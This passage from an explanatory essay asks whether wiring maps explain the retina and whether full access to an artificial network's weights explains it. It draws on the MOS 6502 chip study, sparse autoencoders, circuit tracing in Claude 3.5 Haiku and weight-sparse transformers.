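| Learning: identities of Kenyon cells shuffled | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Direction memory: whole circuit rewired | +0.72 | +0.61 | No suitable data |
| Direction memory: one loop of connections shuffled | +0.37 | +0.18 | No suitable data |

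The result in the second row reversed because of one value that had not been measured, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. The real wiring did best when this share was low, but recent imaging puts it at about 44%. Near that value, the model with the real wiring learned the task in only one of 120 settings, while two kinds of shuffled network learned it in 34% and 28% of settings. As Liu concludes, this is better evidence of a flaw in the model than in the wiring, because real flies do learn.

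The motion model of 2024 showed the same bias. Liu rotated its wiring by 180 degrees, which should barely matter because the rotated network can perform the task almost as well with a suitable readout. But with the values and readout trained on the real wiring, the error rose by 32%. Scrambling the synapse counts across positions, which destroys the pattern of inputs, raised the error by only 7%. After another 20,000 rounds of training, the rotated network still had a larger error than the scrambled one in all five models tested. Liu could not reproduce the original training from scratch, so it is unclear how well a scrambled network would do with the same full training as the real one.

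Correig-Fraga and colleagues avoided the bias from shared values by training every network separately. Liu did not test their model, but the third comparison identifies the restriction it lacks, which is that strengths must agree with measurements from flies. The two papers are compatible if Correig-Fraga and colleagues are claiming only that the wiring makes their results possible. Only a model with realistic strengths could support the stronger claim that the wiring explains how flies see.

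Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, found that artificial networks learned three decision tasks better when their starting weights came from activity recorded in mouse cortex. Assigning those weights to different neurons made no significant difference, so a benefit from biological data need not depend on which particular neurons connect.

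### What a retinal model would need

Virgili and Marre argue that even a complete wiring diagram of the retina would probably not be enough to build a working model of ganglion cells from the bottom up, because too many synaptic strengths and ion channels would remain unknown. They propose using the approach taken for the fly instead, optimising the model either to perform a task or to maximise the information sent to the brain. Researchers could then inactivate one cell type in experiments to check whether the corresponding part of the model has the same function.

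A rough calculation suggests that the number of unknown values would not be the main obstacle. Kerschensteiner's counts give about 122 types of neuron in the mouse retina. If about 14% of type pairs connect, as in the fly model, there would be some 2,100 synaptic strengths and 244 response times and resting voltages, about three times as many unknowns as in the fly.

This count assumes cells as simple as the fly model's, but a starburst cell would need several compartments, voltage-gated channels, and inputs at the right distances. Gap junctions would add more unknowns. Virgili and Marre also expect models based on a static diagram to have trouble with new kinds of stimuli, because real circuits adapt.

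Choosing the task would also be difficult, and the choice could determine which cells appear to work. Motion was an obvious choice for the fly's motion pathways, but a type of retinal ganglion cell may serve several behaviours, and one behaviour may depend on several types. For example, tOFF alpha cells help mice escape from approaching objects and are also sensitive to whether an image recurs after an eye movement. Virgili and Marre suggest optimising for specific behaviours, such as locating prey. But mice hunt normally without retinal direction selectivity, so a model trained only to locate prey might never need it, while a model trained to stabilise the image would.

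Virgili and Marre add that optimisation may also miss the real solution because evolution modifies existing circuits. Evolution may therefore produce a solution that is easy to reach from the ancestral circuit, even when others would perform equally well.

Some network models of the retina already use measured wiring. According to Virgili and Marre, Schwartz and colleagues (2012) used reconstructed connections between bipolar cells and one type of ganglion cell to predict the ganglion cell's responses to textures at various orientations. Ding, Srivastava and their colleagues also used measured synapse positions in their starburst simulations. These models cover one cell type or a small circuit, so they cannot show whether wiring and a few recordings would predict the rest of the retina.

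### A decisive test with Eyewire II

Eyewire II could provide such a test because it contains reconstructed cells and their light responses from the same retina. Researchers would have to finish assigning synapses to their presynaptic and postsynaptic cells before building the model, at least for the recorded ganglion cells and the neurons that provide their input.

Researchers could then fit the unknown values to some of the recorded cells and predict the others. They should withhold whole types of ganglion cell, not just individual cells. Cells of one type often respond alike, so a model could predict a withheld cell by copying its neighbours of the same type, without learning anything from that cell's inputs. To predict a type with no recordings in the training set, the model would have to use the wiring.

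The real wiring should compete with at least three alternatives: connections shuffled between cells within reach of each other, connections estimated from Peters' rule, and a model that uses only the depth and shape of each ganglion cell's dendrites. As Liu's results imply, researchers would have to fit each model separately and exclude values that contradict existing measurements, such as the duration of glutamate release onto starburst dendrites. The benefit of the map would then be:

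accuracy on withheld types with the real wiring − accuracy of the best alternative

Ströh and colleagues showed five outdoor clips repeatedly. The variation between showings would set an upper limit on how accurately any model could predict responses, since no model can predict random variation. The models would also need to account for accumulated light, which probably changed the responses of ON starburst cells between patches.

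If the real wiring predicted the withheld types better than every alternative, and repeated fits nearly agreed, the combination view would have strong support in the retina. If equally good fits disagreed, the researchers could look for the cell type whose response would best distinguish the fits and record from it in another retina. The 224 recorded ganglion cells average only five or six per type and come from one mouse, so a success would need repeating in a second animal.

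## Does access to every weight explain an artificial network?

A model of the retina depends on many values that nobody has measured, but an artificial neural network has no such gaps. It is a program made of simple units, each of which adds up numbers from other units and passes on a result. A file holds all its weights, the numbers that set the strength and sign of every connection. An automatic process called training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design this process but in almost all cases don't understand the mechanisms it creates. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out these mechanisms, often in large language models, which generate text.

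The retina suggests a pessimistic argument about this work:

1. A wiring map did not suffice to explain the retina.
2. The weights of an artificial network are a kind of wiring map.
3. Therefore, the weights will not suffice to explain an artificial network.

The premise about the retina is broadly true. Even the antiparallel rule, the map's clearest success, needed recordings to become an explanation, and several mechanisms for the starburst dendrite fit the same anatomy. But a map can fall short because it omits facts that affect the response, or because nobody can interpret the facts it contains. The retinal maps fell short mostly because they omitted facts such as synaptic strength, timing and recent light, so they are weak evidence about an artificial network, for which researchers already have all the facts.

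### What weights contain that a wiring map lacks

The premise that weights are a kind of wiring map is much less secure. In a simple artificial network, the activity *x* of unit *i* is:

*x*ᵢ = *f*(Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ)

The sum runs over the units *j* that feed into unit *i*. The weight *w* gives the exact strength and sign of each connection, *b* is a constant learned in training, and *f* is a fixed function chosen by the programmer, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. For a real neuron, a wiring diagram supplied only the number of synapses, not their strengths.

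A computer can reproduce the activity of every unit in an artificial network from the weights, the program that uses them and an input. Language models are slightly more complicated because their effective connections change with the input. Their attention layers move information between positions in a text, and the text affects how much moves and from where. Retinal responses can also change while the wiring stays fixed, but in a language model the weights contain the rule for the change.

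Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists other advantages of studying artificial networks. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of stimuli, without noise, and return to the same units later. They can silence a unit, activate it or edit a single connection, then run the network again. Different laboratories can study the same network, whereas no two retinas have the same neurons. To find out what drives a unit, researchers can start with an image of random noise and adjust it step by step until the unit responds strongly.

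Olah's examples come mostly from networks that recognise images, which have the extra advantage of applying the same weights at every position in the image. As a result, the early visual layers of one network, InceptionV1, contain only about 1,000 distinct units. Olah compares this with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex. He thinks people can read algorithms directly from the weights of such a network, though he calls the task tricky.

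Some of this work passed a strict test. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers worked out how an image network detects curves, then replaced the relevant parts with simple handmade ones. An explanation good enough to build a working replacement is unlikely to be just a plausible story about recorded activity.

The argument from the retina fails as stated, because a network's weights include much of what a retinal map leaves out. Access to every weight might still not explain the network if complete information is hard to turn into an explanation. A computer chip is a useful test of this possibility.

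### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as electrical switches. The reconstruction was accurate enough for a simulated chip to run video games, and Jonas and Kording could record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

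They first disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still produced its opening image. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. The transistors form parts of general-purpose circuits, such as those that add numbers, and a game fails if it depends on a circuit that no longer works. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that some transistors specialise in Donkey Kong.

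Recordings were misleading in a similar way. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip resembled brain rhythms but revealed little about the flow of information. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some tracked real signals, such as the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but finding these did not explain how the chip computes.

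Analysing the chip's wiring diagram gave similarly limited results. An algorithm that groups neurons by their connections sorted the transistors in part of the chip into several types. Some of these groups had recognisable functions, such as storing a value between clock cycles, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Helmstaedter and colleagues had also used connections to separate types of bipolar cell, but they could check their groups by seeing whether the cells in each one tiled the retina.

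Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like because engineering students learn one. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding two stored numbers) and moves on to the next. None of the methods they tried produced this description. The study is strong evidence that complete data, and even a perfect simulation, do not amount to an explanation.

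Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study is weaker evidence that an explanation is out of reach. They say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. They chose not to write simpler programs for the chip because neuroscientists cannot do the equivalent with a brain. They also say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them, and they warn against generalising too readily from chips to brains. They criticise the methods, and describe the wiring diagram as the crucial first step towards simulating the chip.

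*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that there is little empirical evidence that neuroscience's common tools quickly identify the phenomena of interest, and that researchers should test them on artificial networks. These networks resemble brains more closely than a processor does, but a tool's results are harder to check on them, because nobody can fully explain a large trained network the way an engineer can explain a chip.

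| | Retina | MOS 6502 chip | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Partly mapped, mostly without strengths | All known | All known, with strengths and signs |
| Activity | Recorded in some cells for some stimuli | Available for every transistor | Available for every unit |
| Useful units of description | Cell types, and sometimes parts of a cell | Adders, registers and other circuits known from the design | Disputed |
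| Overall task | Inferred from behaviour and theory | Known from the design | Set by training |

### Units that mix several concepts

Retinal neurons come in recognisable types, which gives retinal anatomists an advantage over interpretability researchers. The cell is a good unit to start with, although starburst dendrites show that it is not always the right one. The forum post *the case for radical optimism about interpretability* suggests that the energy brain activity requires may also keep computations concentrated in particular places, which would make them easier to find.

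In language models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads, which move information within an attention layer. Whole layers also seem too coarse to be the network's natural parts.

A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern of activity. For example, two units can represent three concepts:

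A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later unit multiplies each of the two current values by the matching value in the concept's pattern and adds the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so replacing negative values with zero leaves only A. But the first unit has the same value for B and C, so a researcher who recorded only that unit could not tell them apart. If all three concepts occur together, their patterns cancel. The scheme therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

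To recover the concepts, researchers often train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts the model's activity into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and is trained to reconstruct the original activity from them. People or other models label each feature based on the text that activates it.

The reconstruction loses a lot. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% as much computation. The features also depend on the text used to find them. Dictionaries trained on general text usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations had them.

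The labels need testing too. People can often find a plausible explanation even for an arbitrary pattern of activity. In one language model, people gave the same pattern very different meanings depending on which collection of text they examined. As with the tuned transistors, activity that accompanies a concept may have no role in computing it.

Sharkey and colleagues raise the more basic objection that these methods break down the network's activity but not the mechanism that produces it. On this view, interpretability researchers can describe some of the signals but still have to explain how the weights transform them. This reverses the usual problem in retinal research, where anatomists had a map of connections and needed to know what passed along them.

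### Tracing one answer through a language model

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tried to connect features into mechanisms. They trained a replacement for the parts of a model that process information at each position in the text, using features in place of the original units. For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word. They pruned the resulting graph of the computation to its most influential parts.

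In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the same team applied the method to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to the answer, Austin. To test this path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California. The model then answered Sacramento, California's capital. This is good evidence that the Texas features affect the answer, because the researchers changed the features without changing the question.

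The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel mechanisms, which starburst dendrites also have, in almost every prompt they investigated. Even with access to all the weights, researchers still have to work out how much each mechanism contributes, but the experiments are much easier because they can block one or more paths and repeat the same prompt.

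Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful cases covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The underlying method has several limitations:

- **Accuracy.** In a smaller model, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original for 50% of test prompts. The test used only words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but these terms have no explanation.
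- **Attention.** The graphs take the movement of information between positions as given. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later contains the word "Aunt" again, the graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text. It does not show that the model found the name by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before.
- **Inactive features.** The graphs normally show only active features, so they can miss the effect of suppressing one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress others that lead the model to say it can't answer. To explain a false answer, researchers may need to know why those features stayed inactive.

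The replacement model may also produce the right output by the wrong mechanism, as some models fitted to retinal recordings did. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared the graphs with experiments on the original model. The calculated influence of one feature on another agreed fairly well with the effect of removing the first feature (a rank correlation of 0.72). When they altered activity in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of effects than for long ones.

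The method also produces a set of connections between features that applies to every prompt, which is closer to a wiring diagram. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "connectome" of the replacement model. It helped them understand simple addition, where features for sums such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 feed into features for numbers ending in 5. They found most of the other connections hard to interpret, partly because many seemed to be interference with no clear role in the computation. Even with exact strengths and signs, a map of every connection was usually less informative than a graph for one prompt.

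### Training networks to be easier to read

If trained networks are hard to divide into meaningful parts, researchers can try training them differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

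They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit in each model that could do each task. To test a circuit, they froze all the other units at their average activity and checked that it still worked. For the same accuracy, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with similar overall performance. Removing only the units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

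One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes (units or the channels between them) and nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the other unit's value to the end of the text. The sign of that value determines the closing mark.

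Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far:

depth signal = opening brackets ÷ length of the text

Suppose the model uses two closing brackets when the signal is above 0.15. With two opening brackets in a text of ten words or symbols, the signal is 0.2 and the model correctly uses two. In a text of 40, the signal falls to 0.05 and the model uses only one. These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of error from the circuit and found that long lists did cause it. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. This was a better test than most predictions from the 2013 retinal map received, because the mechanism implied a specific failure that the researchers could look for immediately.

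These circuits are still far from explaining a whole network. Gao and colleagues studied three in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts omitted from the simplified account add 1,217 more. They think this circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task in advance.

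Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models. The researchers have tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a way to translate between their activity. In early tests, they could change the dense model's output as expected by changing the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark. This method could make sparse models useful for studying particular behaviours in dense ones, but it does not yet explain a whole dense model.

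*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an explanation that passes two complementary checks, a far larger fraction than in dense models. But one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation based on one kind of text may not apply to another.

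### What a computation is for

Researchers know more about the overall purpose of an artificial network than about that of a retina, because the network's developers specified the measure of success used in training, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Researchers have to infer a retina's purpose from the animal's behaviour, and they can be wrong, as they were about direction selectivity and hunting.

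But we can know a network's purpose without knowing the purpose of each part. Lindsey and colleagues often found features in the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that became active just before a particular word and made that word less likely. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence but are unsure of their exact role, or why they are so common. Although the researchers had the weights, could record the features and could see their immediate effect on the output, they did not know why training had produced them.

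### Enough in principle, but not yet in practice

There is a strong case that full access is enough in principle. The weights, the program and the input determine the probability of each possible next word, and researchers can measure the effect of any change. If two explanations predict different results for some input or intervention, an experiment can always distinguish between them. Physiologists cannot always do this, because fixing a retina for electron microscopy ends all recording from it.

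In small networks, access to every weight can lead to an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues describe a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. It used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. People probably would not have guessed this method, but researchers recognised it afterwards.

Being able to run any experiment does not help much when there are too many to run. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments can receive about 10⁴⁷ different inputs ten items long. Researchers therefore need an explanation that is much shorter than the weights but still predicts how the model will respond to new inputs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some complex abilities may have no such explanation. Nobody has shown this, but the circuits found so far are too few and too simple to rule it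 out.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend judging explanations by whether they help with practical tasks, in fair comparisons with other methods and without choosing only favourable examples. In early 2025 they reported that interpretability tools had not been consistently useful in such tests. This matters most for safety, where researchers want to rule out dangerous mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method would very likely miss important computations, so finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.
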